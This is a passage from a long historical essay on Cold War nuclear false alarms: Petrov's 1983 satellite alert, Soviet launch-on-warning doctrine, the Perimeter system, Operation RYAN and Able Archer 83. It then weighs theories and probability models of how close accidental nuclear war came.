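Some retellings also describe Petrov as keeping quiet, when he actually told his superiors that the alarm was wrong. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes him as waiting for corroborating evidence instead of alerting his superiors, and credits "his actions, or inaction" with almost certainly averting a disaster. But the computer passed the alarm up the chain of command without him, so it would have stood if he had said nothing.

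They did not thank Petrov for it. A high-level commission investigated, and Petrov believed that its members tried to blame him to avoid admitting that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. The minister of defense had what one semi-official history calls a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

### The officers above Petrov

Writing for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project in 2022, Podvig praised Petrov's courage but disputed that he had saved the world. Serpukhov-15 had at least three command posts above it, those of the warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff. The alarm had apparently gone automatically all the way to the General Staff, as earlier alarms had, and officers at each level could judge it for themselves. In 2022 Podvig wrote that somebody would certainly have recognized the alarm as false, but in his 2025 paper he called this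 only likely, which is as much as the evidence supports. Officers had caught the false alarm of 1978, but in 1983, a much more dangerous year, they would have been judging a confirmed report.

If they had all believed the alarm, the General Staff's duty officer would have set up a conference call that probably included the general secretary, the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the general secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone. The most these leaders could have done at that point was issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command connected the links that would transmit one. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even after an explosion, the leaders could have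 decided not to retaliate, for example if they thought a single missile had been launched by accident.

Under this procedure, a false alarm would end on its own about half an hour after the first report, when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. Sunlit clouds over Montana could trigger a false satellite warning but not the sensors that registered nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union.

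That half hour would still have been risky. The preliminary command would have made Soviet forces more ready to launch, and if American intelligence had noticed, the United States might have raised its own alert level. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or said nothing.

### The dispute over Soviet launch on warning

Podvig's case depends on whether Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions. Soviet planners distinguished three kinds of response, which English writers have often confused.

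| Soviet term | When the missiles leave | English equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | Before the first enemy warhead lands | Launch on warning |
| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | After the first explosions, while the attack continues | Launch under attack |
| *Otvetnyy udar* | After the attack | Ride-out |

In the American war plan of 1979, "launch under attack" meant launching before the first impact, so the same English phrase describes different policies in the United States and the Soviet Union.

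Podvig once made a related mistake in a 2001 book he edited, whose chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* described launch on warning as the main Soviet option. Gennady Khromov, who had worked on strategic weapons for the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, corrected this in handwritten notes on a copy of the book. He wrote that the leaders could use the minutes before impact to decide and prepare the forces, but that the order to launch could come "only after first nuclear explosions" on their territory. Podvig published the notes through the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) and admitted that the book had borrowed too much from the American debate.

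Soviet planners had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s, during a dispute between missile design bureaus that became known as the "small civil war". A government commission instead recommended riding out an attack before retaliating, much as Albert Wohlstetter had advised the Americans. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so many ICBMs would probably survive. Retaliation also did not require many missiles to survive. According to one Soviet document, planners expected only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers to survive an attack but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

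Another reason was that the Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States, so its radars detected ICBMs late. Podvig argues that adding satellites did not give the leaders more time to decide, although he and his co-authors had earlier credited Oko with about 15 extra minutes. The two claims are compatible because the extra minutes help only a government that is willing to launch on satellite warning alone, without waiting for radar confirmation.

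In the early 1980s the Soviet military began preparing to launch while an attack was still in progress, which required missiles that could take off among nuclear explosions. Engineers hardened a new version of the SS-18, from its electronics to its outer skin. Khromov said the program cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s. The expense would have made little sense if Soviet leaders had counted on launching before the first warhead landed.

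Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, disagreed about where Soviet planning ended up. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, the Soviet Union adopted the same hair-trigger posture for its ICBMs as the United States. Blair (1993) argued in *The logic of accidental nuclear war* that the command systems of both superpowers had become highly vulnerable to attack and dependent on launch on warning, using sensors of doubtful reliability. If a few warheads can kill the only people able to order retaliation, those people have a strong reason to act before the warheads arrive.

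In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, Blair described safety features in Soviet nuclear control that often exceeded American standards. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically have carried out a launch on warning. The two disagree about how Soviet leaders intended to use it, and few leadership documents are available to settle the question.

A CIA report in the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025), a collection of declassified records, does not help Blair's case. The collection's editors read it as showing a Soviet doctrine of launch on warning, but the passage they quote describes a "strong bias for preemption", which means striking first when the other side seems about to attack. The passage also concerns a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact that is already going nuclear, so it proves little about how Moscow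 would have answered a satellite alarm in peacetime. It does make it harder to describe Soviet planning as purely retaliatory, as Podvig tends to do.

Podvig has the better case about the night of September 26, because he can describe the procedure step by step and has an insider's written statement about the crucial step. But the evidence comes from a few people, and a procedure is a good guide to behavior only if frightened leaders follow it. Russia's present policy is less clear. Since 2020 its published doctrine has expressly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on the way. Podvig suspects that the government may have written this partly to keep its adversaries guessing, as American presidents did.

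### Perimeter

If a country waits for explosions before retaliating, the first one may kill everyone who is entitled to order a response. To address this problem, the Soviet Union began developing Perimeter in the 1970s, a set of rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If the normal communication lines had been destroyed, these rockets would take off and broadcast the launch order and unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes while they flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their local crews.

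A reserve command post could fire the rockets only if three conditions were met. The leaders had to have given permission beforehand, most likely with the preliminary command. Sensors had to have registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the post had to have lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff.

Western writers often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand". Blair (1993) revealed it to American newspaper readers in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He described an exercise on November 13, 1984, in which the Soviet Union fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart, and wrote that the system would launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. The designers considered an automatic version, in which the missiles would launch unless somebody stopped them in time. According to the 2001 chapter, the leadership rejected it because the countdown might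 be impossible to stop. Podvig agrees that Perimeter never operated that way and that a person had to decide whether to launch, although nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had.

Perimeter could reduce the danger of a false alarm, because leaders who trusted that retaliation would follow even if they were killed could wait to see whether the warheads were real. But it also meant that a few officers in a bunker might have to decide on nuclear war without being able to consult anyone. Because Moscow kept the system secret, Perimeter could not deter an American strike on the leadership. Soviet officials discussed activating an automatic mode in a crisis and telling the adversary about it, but the idea found too little support.

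If Soviet forces were still testing Perimeter in November 1984, their leaders may not have been able to rely on it when Petrov's alarm sounded more than a year earlier. They might therefore have felt more pressure to act before impact in 1983 than they did once the system was in service, which weakens Podvig's argument somewhat.

### Operation RYAN

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, was meanwhile searching worldwide for strategic warning, meaning signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, started the search in 1981, the year before he succeeded Brezhnev as Soviet leader. The operation's name, RYAN, came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Most of what is known about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence.

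*The 1983 War Scare* (Jones 2013), a collection of documents, includes a telegram that Gordievsky said KGB headquarters sent to London on November 5, 1983. It told officers to assume that only seven to ten days might pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the order to strike. They were to watch for consultations between the American and British governments, alerts at military bases and new channels of communication. Gordievsky published only an English translation of the telegram, so historians have to take its authenticity largely on trust.

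These indicators all appear before a war, but also during exercises, summit meetings and routine changes of equipment. An indicator is useful only if it is much more common before an attack than at other times, and anyone who uses it has to count the days when it is absent. Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues in London did not expect an attack but reported suspicious signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters could then treat their reports as confirmation of the danger and ask for more.

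An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose headquarters lists ten independent signs, each present on one ordinary day in five but on three days in four when an attack is coming. Officers find two of the signs and report only those. Each sign they find multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.75 ÷ 0.20, or 3.75, so their report makes the odds look about 14 times as high as before. But each of the eight missing signs multiplies the odds by 0.25 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.31. When all ten signs are counted, the odds fall to about 1/780 of what they were.

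A list of signs to look for addresses the problem Roberta Wohlstetter saw at Pearl Harbor, where irrelevant reports hid the real signs, but it makes analysts more likely to mistake irrelevant reports for real signs.

### What was new in Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced the change from conventional to nuclear war. Staffs exchanged messages, and no troops took part. In the 1983 scenario, forces called Orange, representing the Warsaw Pact, invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons. NATO's supreme commander asked for permission to use nuclear weapons, and his staff simulated a first limited strike on the morning of November 9. Orange kept advancing, and the staff simulated a second strike on November 11. The exercise ended on schedule.

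Jones lists several ways in which Able Archer 83 differed from the exercises of earlier years. NATO tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, including consultations with small groups in Washington and London representing their governments. Staffs moved from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones, some of them in helmets and gas masks. American airmen repeatedly referred to simulated B-52 flights as "strikes", although the bombers' role in the scenario was supposed to be conventional, and an after-action report expressed concern about anyone who might be listening. According to a British intelligence report of March 1984, NATO had also substantially changed its message formats. In earlier exercises its forces had been on general alert from the start, but this time preliminary messages moved them, on paper, through each stage of alert.

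Several of these changes resembled the signs on the KGB's list. A Soviet listener would have detected unfamiliar messages, high-level consultations and what sounded like a rising alert. On November 8 or 9, according to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its European stations an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases and suggesting that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. There was no such alert. Nobody has produced the telegram, so this account depends on Gordievsky's memory.

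Jones also cites an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe, in 170 flights under radio silence. The airlift was part of Autumn Forge, a larger series of maneuvers that ended with Able Archer. Most of the soldiers came for Reforger, which the United States was holding for the fifteenth time, with 27 observers attending under the Helsinki accords of 1975. Soviet officers had seen all of this before. Able Archer 83 even included less simulated nuclear warfare than previous exercises, because its scenario began at an earlier stage of the crisis.

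Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later claimed that he pulled the president and other leaders out of the exercise to avoid alarming Moscow. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not remember this, and the chief historian at NATO's military headquarters wrote that nobody had planned for national leaders to take part.

Weinberger nevertheless understood how an exercise could look to an adversary. He recalled a large annual maneuver in North Korea that everyone told him was routine. He kept asking, "What if it isn't?" and worried that the United States had already lost five days to prepare.

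### The Soviet air alert and Perroots's choice

During Able Archer, some Soviet air units prepared for nuclear war. Jones and Hoffman describe the American intelligence in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received orders to load nuclear bombs on one squadron in each regiment and to keep those aircraft at 30 minutes' notice. The head of the Soviet air force extended the alert to units in Poland. At Neuruppin, in East Germany, one squadron asked to leave off an electronic jamming pod because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. American analysts inferred from this that its crews were fitting real weapons, a load they had never carried before.

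Thirty minutes' notice was slow by SAC's standards, but the Soviet Union did not normally keep armed bombers on alert and stored its shorter-range nuclear weapons apart from the aircraft that would carry them. If the intelligence was right, loading those weapons onto aircraft was a much bigger step for Soviet commanders than for American ones.

The timing makes it hard to say simply that the exercise caused the alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the U.S. Air Forces in Europe, later said the alert began on the Wednesday evening before the Soviet holiday of November 7. That was November 2, five days before the exercise began by NATO's dates. Either something else set off the alert, or Soviet listeners were reacting to the preliminary messages. The British report gives some support to the second explanation, since it dates the exercise from November 2.

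Soviet air forces also stopped nearly all flying from November 4 to 10, apart from 36 reconnaissance flights. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence for the White House, later thought they were probably keeping as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Perroots acknowledged that a weekend and a public holiday could explain the quiet days, which is why Western intelligence noticed nothing unusual. On November 9, reconnaissance photographs showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air-defense alert at a base in East Germany. Perroots wrote that the stoppage was already a week old by then.

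At the height of the exercise, General Billy Minter, who commanded the U.S. Air Forces in Europe, asked Perroots whether American forces should respond to the activity in East Germany. Perroots told him there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture", and Minter left the alert level unchanged.

An American alert would have been easy to justify as a precaution, but it would have matched one of the signs on the KGB's list. Soviet commanders could then have armed more aircraft, giving Perroots stronger evidence for a further American alert. He avoided starting this cycle partly because he did not know how far the Soviet preparations had gone. He admitted in a memorandum of January 1989 that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known. Two senior CIA officials replied that the exercise was routine and the Soviet alert abnormally high, and warned that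 another officer in his place might have recommended an alert "that could have serious escalatory consequences".

### What Soviet leaders believed

American intelligence agencies at first concluded, in two estimates in May and August 1984, that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Their main reason was that the Soviet Union had not mobilized widely for war. This is good evidence that nobody in the Kremlin expected an attack within days, but much weaker evidence that the air force took no precautions, since commanders can arm a few squadrons without believing that war is coming.

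The Advisory Board disagreed in February 1990, after Perroots's memorandum had led it to review the episode and conduct more than 75 interviews. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or answer an attack launched under cover of the exercise. It wrote that the United States might have placed relations "on a hair trigger". It accused the agencies of assuming that because Americans knew they would not start a war, the Kremlin must know it too. But Soviet leaders could have been worried by the exercise without expecting an imminent attack, so both the estimates and the review could be right about them.

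The historian Simon Miles made the fullest case against a war scare in his 2020 article "The War Scare That Wasn't". Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he argued that RYAN was far from operational in November 1983 and that the Pact's observers followed Able Archer calmly. If he is right about RYAN, the KGB could not yet have built the self-confirming system that many accounts describe, though its headquarters could still have sent worried telegrams. His evidence on the observers is harder to weigh against the air alert, because military intelligence officers may have watched the exercise without alarm while air force commanders prepared for a possible attack.

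Others had expressed similar doubts. The historian Vojtech Mastny wrote in 2009 that no senior Soviet official in a position to know had remembered any alarm over the exercise. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, told an interviewer in 1990 that he did not recall Able Archer and had felt no immediate threat of war. But he also called Autumn Forge and Reforger the most dangerous NATO exercises and said he had thought at the time that the United States might start a war. He may not have recognized the name Able Archer because Soviet analysts called the whole series Autumn Forge.

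Senior NATO participants interviewed in 2006 did not remember a scare either. Their memories are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may never have heard about the Soviet alert. According to Jones, the United States removed references to it from intelligence it shared with its allies.

Soviet military writing from the time offers some evidence of a general fear of exercises. In February 1984 a Soviet colonel wrote in a confidential General Staff journal that NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that they were difficult to distinguish from preparations for aggression. Soviet doctrine had long held that an attack might begin under cover of maneuvers. But officers who wanted larger budgets or a more vigilant army also had reason to write such things. The CIA report that the National Security Archive published in 2025 acknowledged uncertainty about how much of the war scare reflected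 real fear and how much of it Soviet officials had created or used for their own purposes.

The evidence is therefore strongest for an unusual nuclear alert in part of the Soviet air force, weaker for a belief among senior officers that NATO might be about to attack, and weakest for the popular story that Andropov was close to launching a war. Even the alert is known mainly from American intelligence. Some of the best evidence for it is in Perroots's memorandum, which the State Department first published in February 2021 in a volume of its documentary history of American foreign policy. The text is no longer in that volume. The National Security Archive asked the CIA for the original after the text was published, and sued when the agency refused. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2024 without addressing the published text.

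The State Department went further than the court and withdrew the volume. Reader Supported News' *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History* reports that the version that reappeared in January 2025 lacked the 15 pages containing the memorandum, the CIA's reply and a record of McFarlane's recollections. An official later said that the department did not have to give public notice. The Archive republished the missing pages on November 14, 2025. Their removal does not make them less reliable or prove that they contain major revelations. Historians can still read the text, but they cannot check it against the original or see the intelligence reports on which Perroots relied.

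## Why planning centred on attack, and how close the errors came to war

Cold War planners knew that warning systems could be wrong, but they worried more about a deliberate attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) says that nuclear strategy aimed mainly to deter intentional attack, although governments also took many measures against accidents. The simplest explanation is that an attack seemed the greater danger. A successful first strike would have destroyed the country, whereas officers could hope to catch a false alarm when it came.

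That explains why planning centred on attack, but it doesn't explain some of the gaps. For example, NORAD counted thousands of harmless detections but kept no record before June 1980 of the false messages its own equipment sent. Since the 1980s, several scholars have looked for explanations in how military organizations work.

### The problem an organization chooses to study

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford University researcher Lynn Eden examines a different gap in war planning. For decades, American planners calculated the damage that nuclear blast would do to their targets but left out fire, which for large weapons would often destroy a wider area. Eden argues that an organization decides early which problem it is solving, then hires experts, pays for tests and writes manuals for that problem. After the Second World War, the Air Force wanted to destroy particular installations,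 so it studied blast. Fire research got little money, so fire remained hard to predict, and planners then cited that difficulty as a reason to ignore it.

Applying Eden's argument to false alarms is an inference, because she wasn't writing about them, but it fits the missing records at NORAD quite well. Planners studying whether the force would survive an attack produced detailed estimates of takeoff times and surviving bombers. To answer that question, they didn't need to know how often a working sensor's report became a false message on its way to Nebraska.

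Eden's mechanism fits less well elsewhere. The Air Force required BMEWS to reject false alarms in 1957, and the National Security Council's planners discussed mistaken launches in 1960. The mechanism therefore better explains why the government measured the danger so poorly than why it might have been unaware of it.

### How a short timeline lowers the standard of proof

Bruce Blair thought the launch timetable itself removed the safeguard of confirming an attack before responding. A government that intends to launch before the first warhead lands cannot wait for nuclear explosions to prove it is under attack, so it has to act on weaker evidence. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, the safeguard was lost once launch under attack became part of war planning in the late 1970s.

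In a passage quoted by Barrett and colleagues, Blair also said that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In a quiet year, this meant that both the satellites and the radars had to indicate an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already count as one positive indication, so a false alarm from either the satellites or the radars could be enough for a high-confidence assessment.

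It is reasonable to trust an alarm more in a crisis, but this rule allowed too much trust. In the earlier example of a crisis week with a 1 percent chance of attack, an alarm was real about one time in three, yet NORAD would have reported it to the president with high confidence.

Blair added that in a crisis NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. If read literally, the two rules together would allow a high-confidence warning even when no missile had appeared on any screen. The broken telephone relay that cut off Thule in 1961 could have counted as evidence of an attack.

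These rules are known mainly through Blair's work. He wrote a study of command problems and launch on warning for the Office of Technology Assessment, but the Pentagon classified it so highly that the National Security Archive (2019) has been unable to locate it.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Small failures that would be harmless separately will sometimes combine, and adding safety devices creates more ways for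 them to combine.

The false alarm of June 3, 1980, illustrates the first property. The chip was a trivial part that mattered only in combination with the format of NORAD's line checks and SAC's standing orders to alert the bombers, each of which had a sensible purpose. But the coupling was tight only up to the starting of the bombers' engines. A nuclear strike would have required several more steps, all of them slow and dependent on people agreeing.

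Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* applies Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons. In one of its cases, a backup created a new hazard. SAC worried that it might mistake an attack on the radar at Thule for a communications failure, so it kept an armed B-52 flying nearby to report whether the base still existed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar, the base and the bomber, and SAC might have taken the loss of contact for the start of a Soviet attack.

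Sagan also doubted that military organizations would learn from their errors. They have reasons to protect their reputations, so they blame a cheap chip or a careless operator and leave the design unchanged. According to the National Security Archive, he thought officials had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

The aftermath of the NORAD alarms supports him only in part. After November 1979 the Pentagon relied on a rule about connecting computers, and test data got into the live system twice more. After June 1980 the response was much broader. An appendix to the report by Hart and Goldwater lists plans to bypass a 20-year-old communications device and an audit of more than 400 circuits, which found wiring errors unrelated to the chip. Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more false alerts, which suggests he did not think the system foolproof. The organization did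 learn, but it took several embarrassing failures in eight months, press coverage and a Senate inquiry.

### Two alert systems reacting to each other

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, worried more about how the other side would react to a single fault than about the fault itself. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), he argued that the superpowers had each connected their warning sensors so closely to their forces that the two national systems had begun to behave like one. If American forces went on alert, Soviet sensors would detect the change within minutes. Soviet commanders would not know what the alert meant, but they would have to protect their own forces, and American sensors would then detect those precautions. Bracken compared the danger to the mobilizations of 1914, when each army's preparations forced the next to hurry.

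A false alarm could start a cycle in which, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, one side raises its readiness while it checks the alarm, the other side sees this and responds, and the response seems to confirm the alarm. Two warning systems that are wrong for connected reasons can therefore appear to confirm each other.

Bracken's favorite example is a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, when American commanders received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and Soviet warships moving through the Dardanelles. Moscow had just hinted at using force against Britain and France, and together the reports looked like the start of a war. The aircraft over Turkey turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the ships were on a scheduled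 exercise.

Other writers made the idea much more mechanical. The mathematician Bernard Bereanu modeled the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as four machines, each automatically triggering the next. Marsh rejected this because people checked the data and made the decisions at every stage. Her objection refutes Bereanu's version but not Bracken's, in which careful officers each take a reasonable precaution.

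There have been few tests of Bracken's mechanism, in which each side's alert prompts the other's. During the Cuban crisis, both sides' forces were on alert for about the same 30 days, according to Barrett and colleagues, so the alerts may have fed each other for a time, but they leveled off. There was no known Soviet alert in response to the American ones in 1979 and 1980. The cycle may have begun in November 1983, when Soviet aircraft loaded nuclear bombs during a NATO exercise, but Leonard Perroots stopped it on the American side by advising against an alert. The mechanism is plausible in a severe crisis, but there is little evidence that it operates in ordinary years.

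### The case that war was not close

While Perrow was explaining why accidents were inevitable, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were studying organizations that had surprisingly few of them. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others spent time with air traffic controllers and on aircraft carriers. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. The researchers found that leaders put safety first, several people checked the same thing, junior staff had the authority to act on a problem, and people practised constantly.

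NORAD had some of these features. Officers at four command posts looked at the warning data and had much practice at dismissing harmless signals. Marsh records 3,815 routine missile display conferences in 1980, more than ten a day. However, an organization can learn only from errors it records, and NORAD had not been recording its equipment's false messages. Sagan compared the two theories in his book and concluded that Perrow's fitted the nuclear record better. La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had made a straw man of his group, which had described how some organizations succeed and had never promised that there would be no accidents.

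Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They pointed out that starting the bombers' engines did not automatically lead to a nuclear mission, which would have required many more steps under senior civilian and military control. This is convincing for June, but they were not judging November 1979 or a similar fault in a crisis.

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais extended the argument to the whole nuclear age in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), reviewing 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had nearly always been careful, and that none of the incidents had brought the world to the brink of nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin, also skeptical of alarming accounts, suggests in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear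 war since the Cuban missile crisis.

### The case for luck

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report from the London policy institute Chatham House, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that the world "has, indeed, been lucky", because individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying instructions. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, has since argued that officials and scholars infer from a crisis that ended well that somebody was in control of it, when the outcome may have depended on things that nobody controlled or even knew about. This inference makes people overconfident about the next crisis.

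One of the strongest examples involves a submarine rather than a warning computer. On October 27, 1962, American crews were dropping small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One of the men on board later said that the exhausted captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and that others, including the flotilla's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other survivors doubted parts of this story. Arkhipov was aboard only one of the four submarines sent to Cuba, and American commanders' plans did not rely on him.

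The dispute is partly about what "close" means. Tertrais, like Hart and Goldwater, looks at how many steps separated an incident from war. Chatham House and Pelopidas look at what stopped the incident from escalating and whether anyone had planned it. By either standard, the June 1980 incident was not close, because direct sensor data and a telephone line worked as intended. Perroots's decision in 1983 is much better evidence for luck, because no procedure required it and he later admitted that he might have advised differently if he had known more.

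Petrov's case falls somewhere in between. The Arms Control Association writes that he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow, which would mean his disobedience saved the world. But by Pavel Podvig's account, the alarm had already reached Petrov's superiors automatically, and they would probably have rejected it too.

If there have been 12 technical incidents and none has led to war, that record alone cannot rule out a chance of war of up to about 22 percent per incident. This figure is the usual 95 percent upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), and assumes that the incidents were independent and equally dangerous. Both Tertrais's case and the case against it therefore depend on the details of each incident.

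The list of incidents is also unreliable. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that it will remain biased and incomplete while governments keep records secret, and thinks a fuller list could help establish a minimum level of risk. That would work only if the incidents on it were as serious as they sound. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that leaders "decided against retaliation" six minutes into the November 1979 alarm, but no conference that could have ordered retaliation ever met.

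### The expected attack as a filter

Planning for a massive strike helped officers recognise false alarms, because it gave them an idea of what a real attack would look like, and most malfunctions looked different. In June 1980, officers doubted the screens partly because the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce. In 1983, Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles.

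The effect can be large. The odds that an alarm is real change with what the display shows:

odds after seeing the display = odds before × (share of attacks that look like this ÷ share of faults that look like this)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 attack in 100 would begin with only a handful of missiles, while 90 faults in 100 would show only a handful. A display of five missiles would then divide the odds of a real attack by 90. For the crisis alarm that had a one-in-three chance of being real, that chance would fall to well under 1 percent.

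On November 9, 1979, the same reasoning would have made things worse. The false data showed a mass raid aimed at the targets a Soviet planner would choose. With the same invented figures, a mass raid multiplies the odds of a real attack by about ten, which raises the probability that an alarm during a crisis is real from one in three to about 84 percent. Test data is the one kind of fault almost certain to pass the filter, because people write test scenarios to resemble the attack they expect.

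The satellites and radars detected no attack, which exposed the November alarm as false. If the satellites would miss one mass attack in a hundred, the lack of a satellite detection lowers that 84 percent probability of attack to about 5 percent, and the lack of a radar detection lowers it much further.

Sagan worried that a Soviet missile test might have coincided with one of these alarms, so that the sensors would have detected a real launch. In peacetime this was unlikely. Routine conferences took place about once every six hours in 1979, so the chance of one starting during a given six-minute alarm was under 2 percent, and many of them did not involve a missile. A single test launch would also have matched poorly with a screen showing hundreds. In a crisis, with both sides moving forces and watching each other, a coincidence would have been more likely and harder to dismiss.

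Relying on the expected attack to reject false alarms also makes it easier to miss an unexpected attack, just as raising a sensor's threshold does. An officer who expects a massive strike may dismiss a small one, but a few submarine-launched missiles aimed at Washington would have been among the most dangerous attacks. Hart and Goldwater asked whether trained crews could cope with data that differed from "the most likely scenario".

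### Attempts at a number

Marsh calculated the expected time before the United States entered an accidental war in peacetime. She counted six threat assessment conferences in six years, or one a year. If the president launched on evidence from one kind of sensor, and always chose to retaliate, the expected time could be as short as a year. If he required evidence from two kinds, a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first to leave three minutes for a launch. The chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, so the expected time is more than 19,000 years.

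She concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under the two-sensor rule. Her calculation leaves out faults that affect both data streams and does not cover a crisis. If Blair was right about NORAD's rules, a crisis would have moved the system from her second case toward her first.

Wallace and colleagues concentrated on the crisis. They assumed that both superpowers would then launch on warning, and asked how often a false alarm would still be unresolved when time ran out. Later modelers adopted a simple version of this step, in which the time needed to resolve an alarm varies at random around an average:

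share of alarms unresolved = e^(−decision time ÷ average time to resolve)

In a rough calculation, the risk of leaving a threat unresolved depends heavily on how much time officers have. At the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would produce about 21. If officers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve each one and had 20 minutes, there would be about a 7 percent chance that at least one would remain unresolved. If they had only three minutes, as in a submarine attack, about nine of the 21 would remain unresolved. The published figure of about 50 percent lies between these two results.

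Marsh's criticism concerns the number of alarms. She attributed the rise in possible threats, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling conferences. None of these changes makes an individual signal more convincing. An unresolved alarm also need not lead to war, because a president can decide to wait.

Barrett and colleagues tried to include that decision. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause a disaster. For a mistaken launch to happen, a false alarm has to occur, it has to reach a conference with the president or his Russian counterpart, and the leader has to order a launch. To get the expected number of mistaken launches a year, they multiplied the rate of false alarms by the probabilities of the next two steps, then added the results for several kinds of alarm and for calm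 and crisis periods. Because nobody knows the true inputs, they had a computer draw them at random 10,000 times from ranges they considered credible.

They took the false-alarm rates from NORAD's figures for 1977–1983 and assumed that the Soviet and Russian systems performed similarly. They put the most likely rate of crises at one in 50 years, with an upper limit of three, and gave each crisis a length of 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, a single alarm that officers could not resolve in time might reach the leader even without confirmation from a second sensor. Their June 2013 preprint gives these annual probabilities of a mistaken launch by either country:

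| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm or crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges matter more than the averages. If the annual risk stayed the same for 40 years, the first range would give a total risk of anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 95 percent.

Several inputs contribute heavily to this uncertainty, including the time available for a decision, the yearly number of threat assessment conferences, whether an apparent attack comes from land or from submarines, and the probability that a leader would launch. There is almost no evidence for that last input. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching because of a false warning. In 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, and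 President Boris Yeltsin did not launch. They derived an average launch probability of one in three for calm periods from this single case. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which averages one in two. These are standard ways to represent ignorance, but most people who have studied presidents would find a one-in-three chance of launching in a calm period much too high.

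The method also counts each alarm that officers dismiss without calling the leader as evidence that they will dismiss the next one. A country with fewer false alarms therefore has less evidence of restraint, so halving the alarms in the model reduces the risk by less than half.

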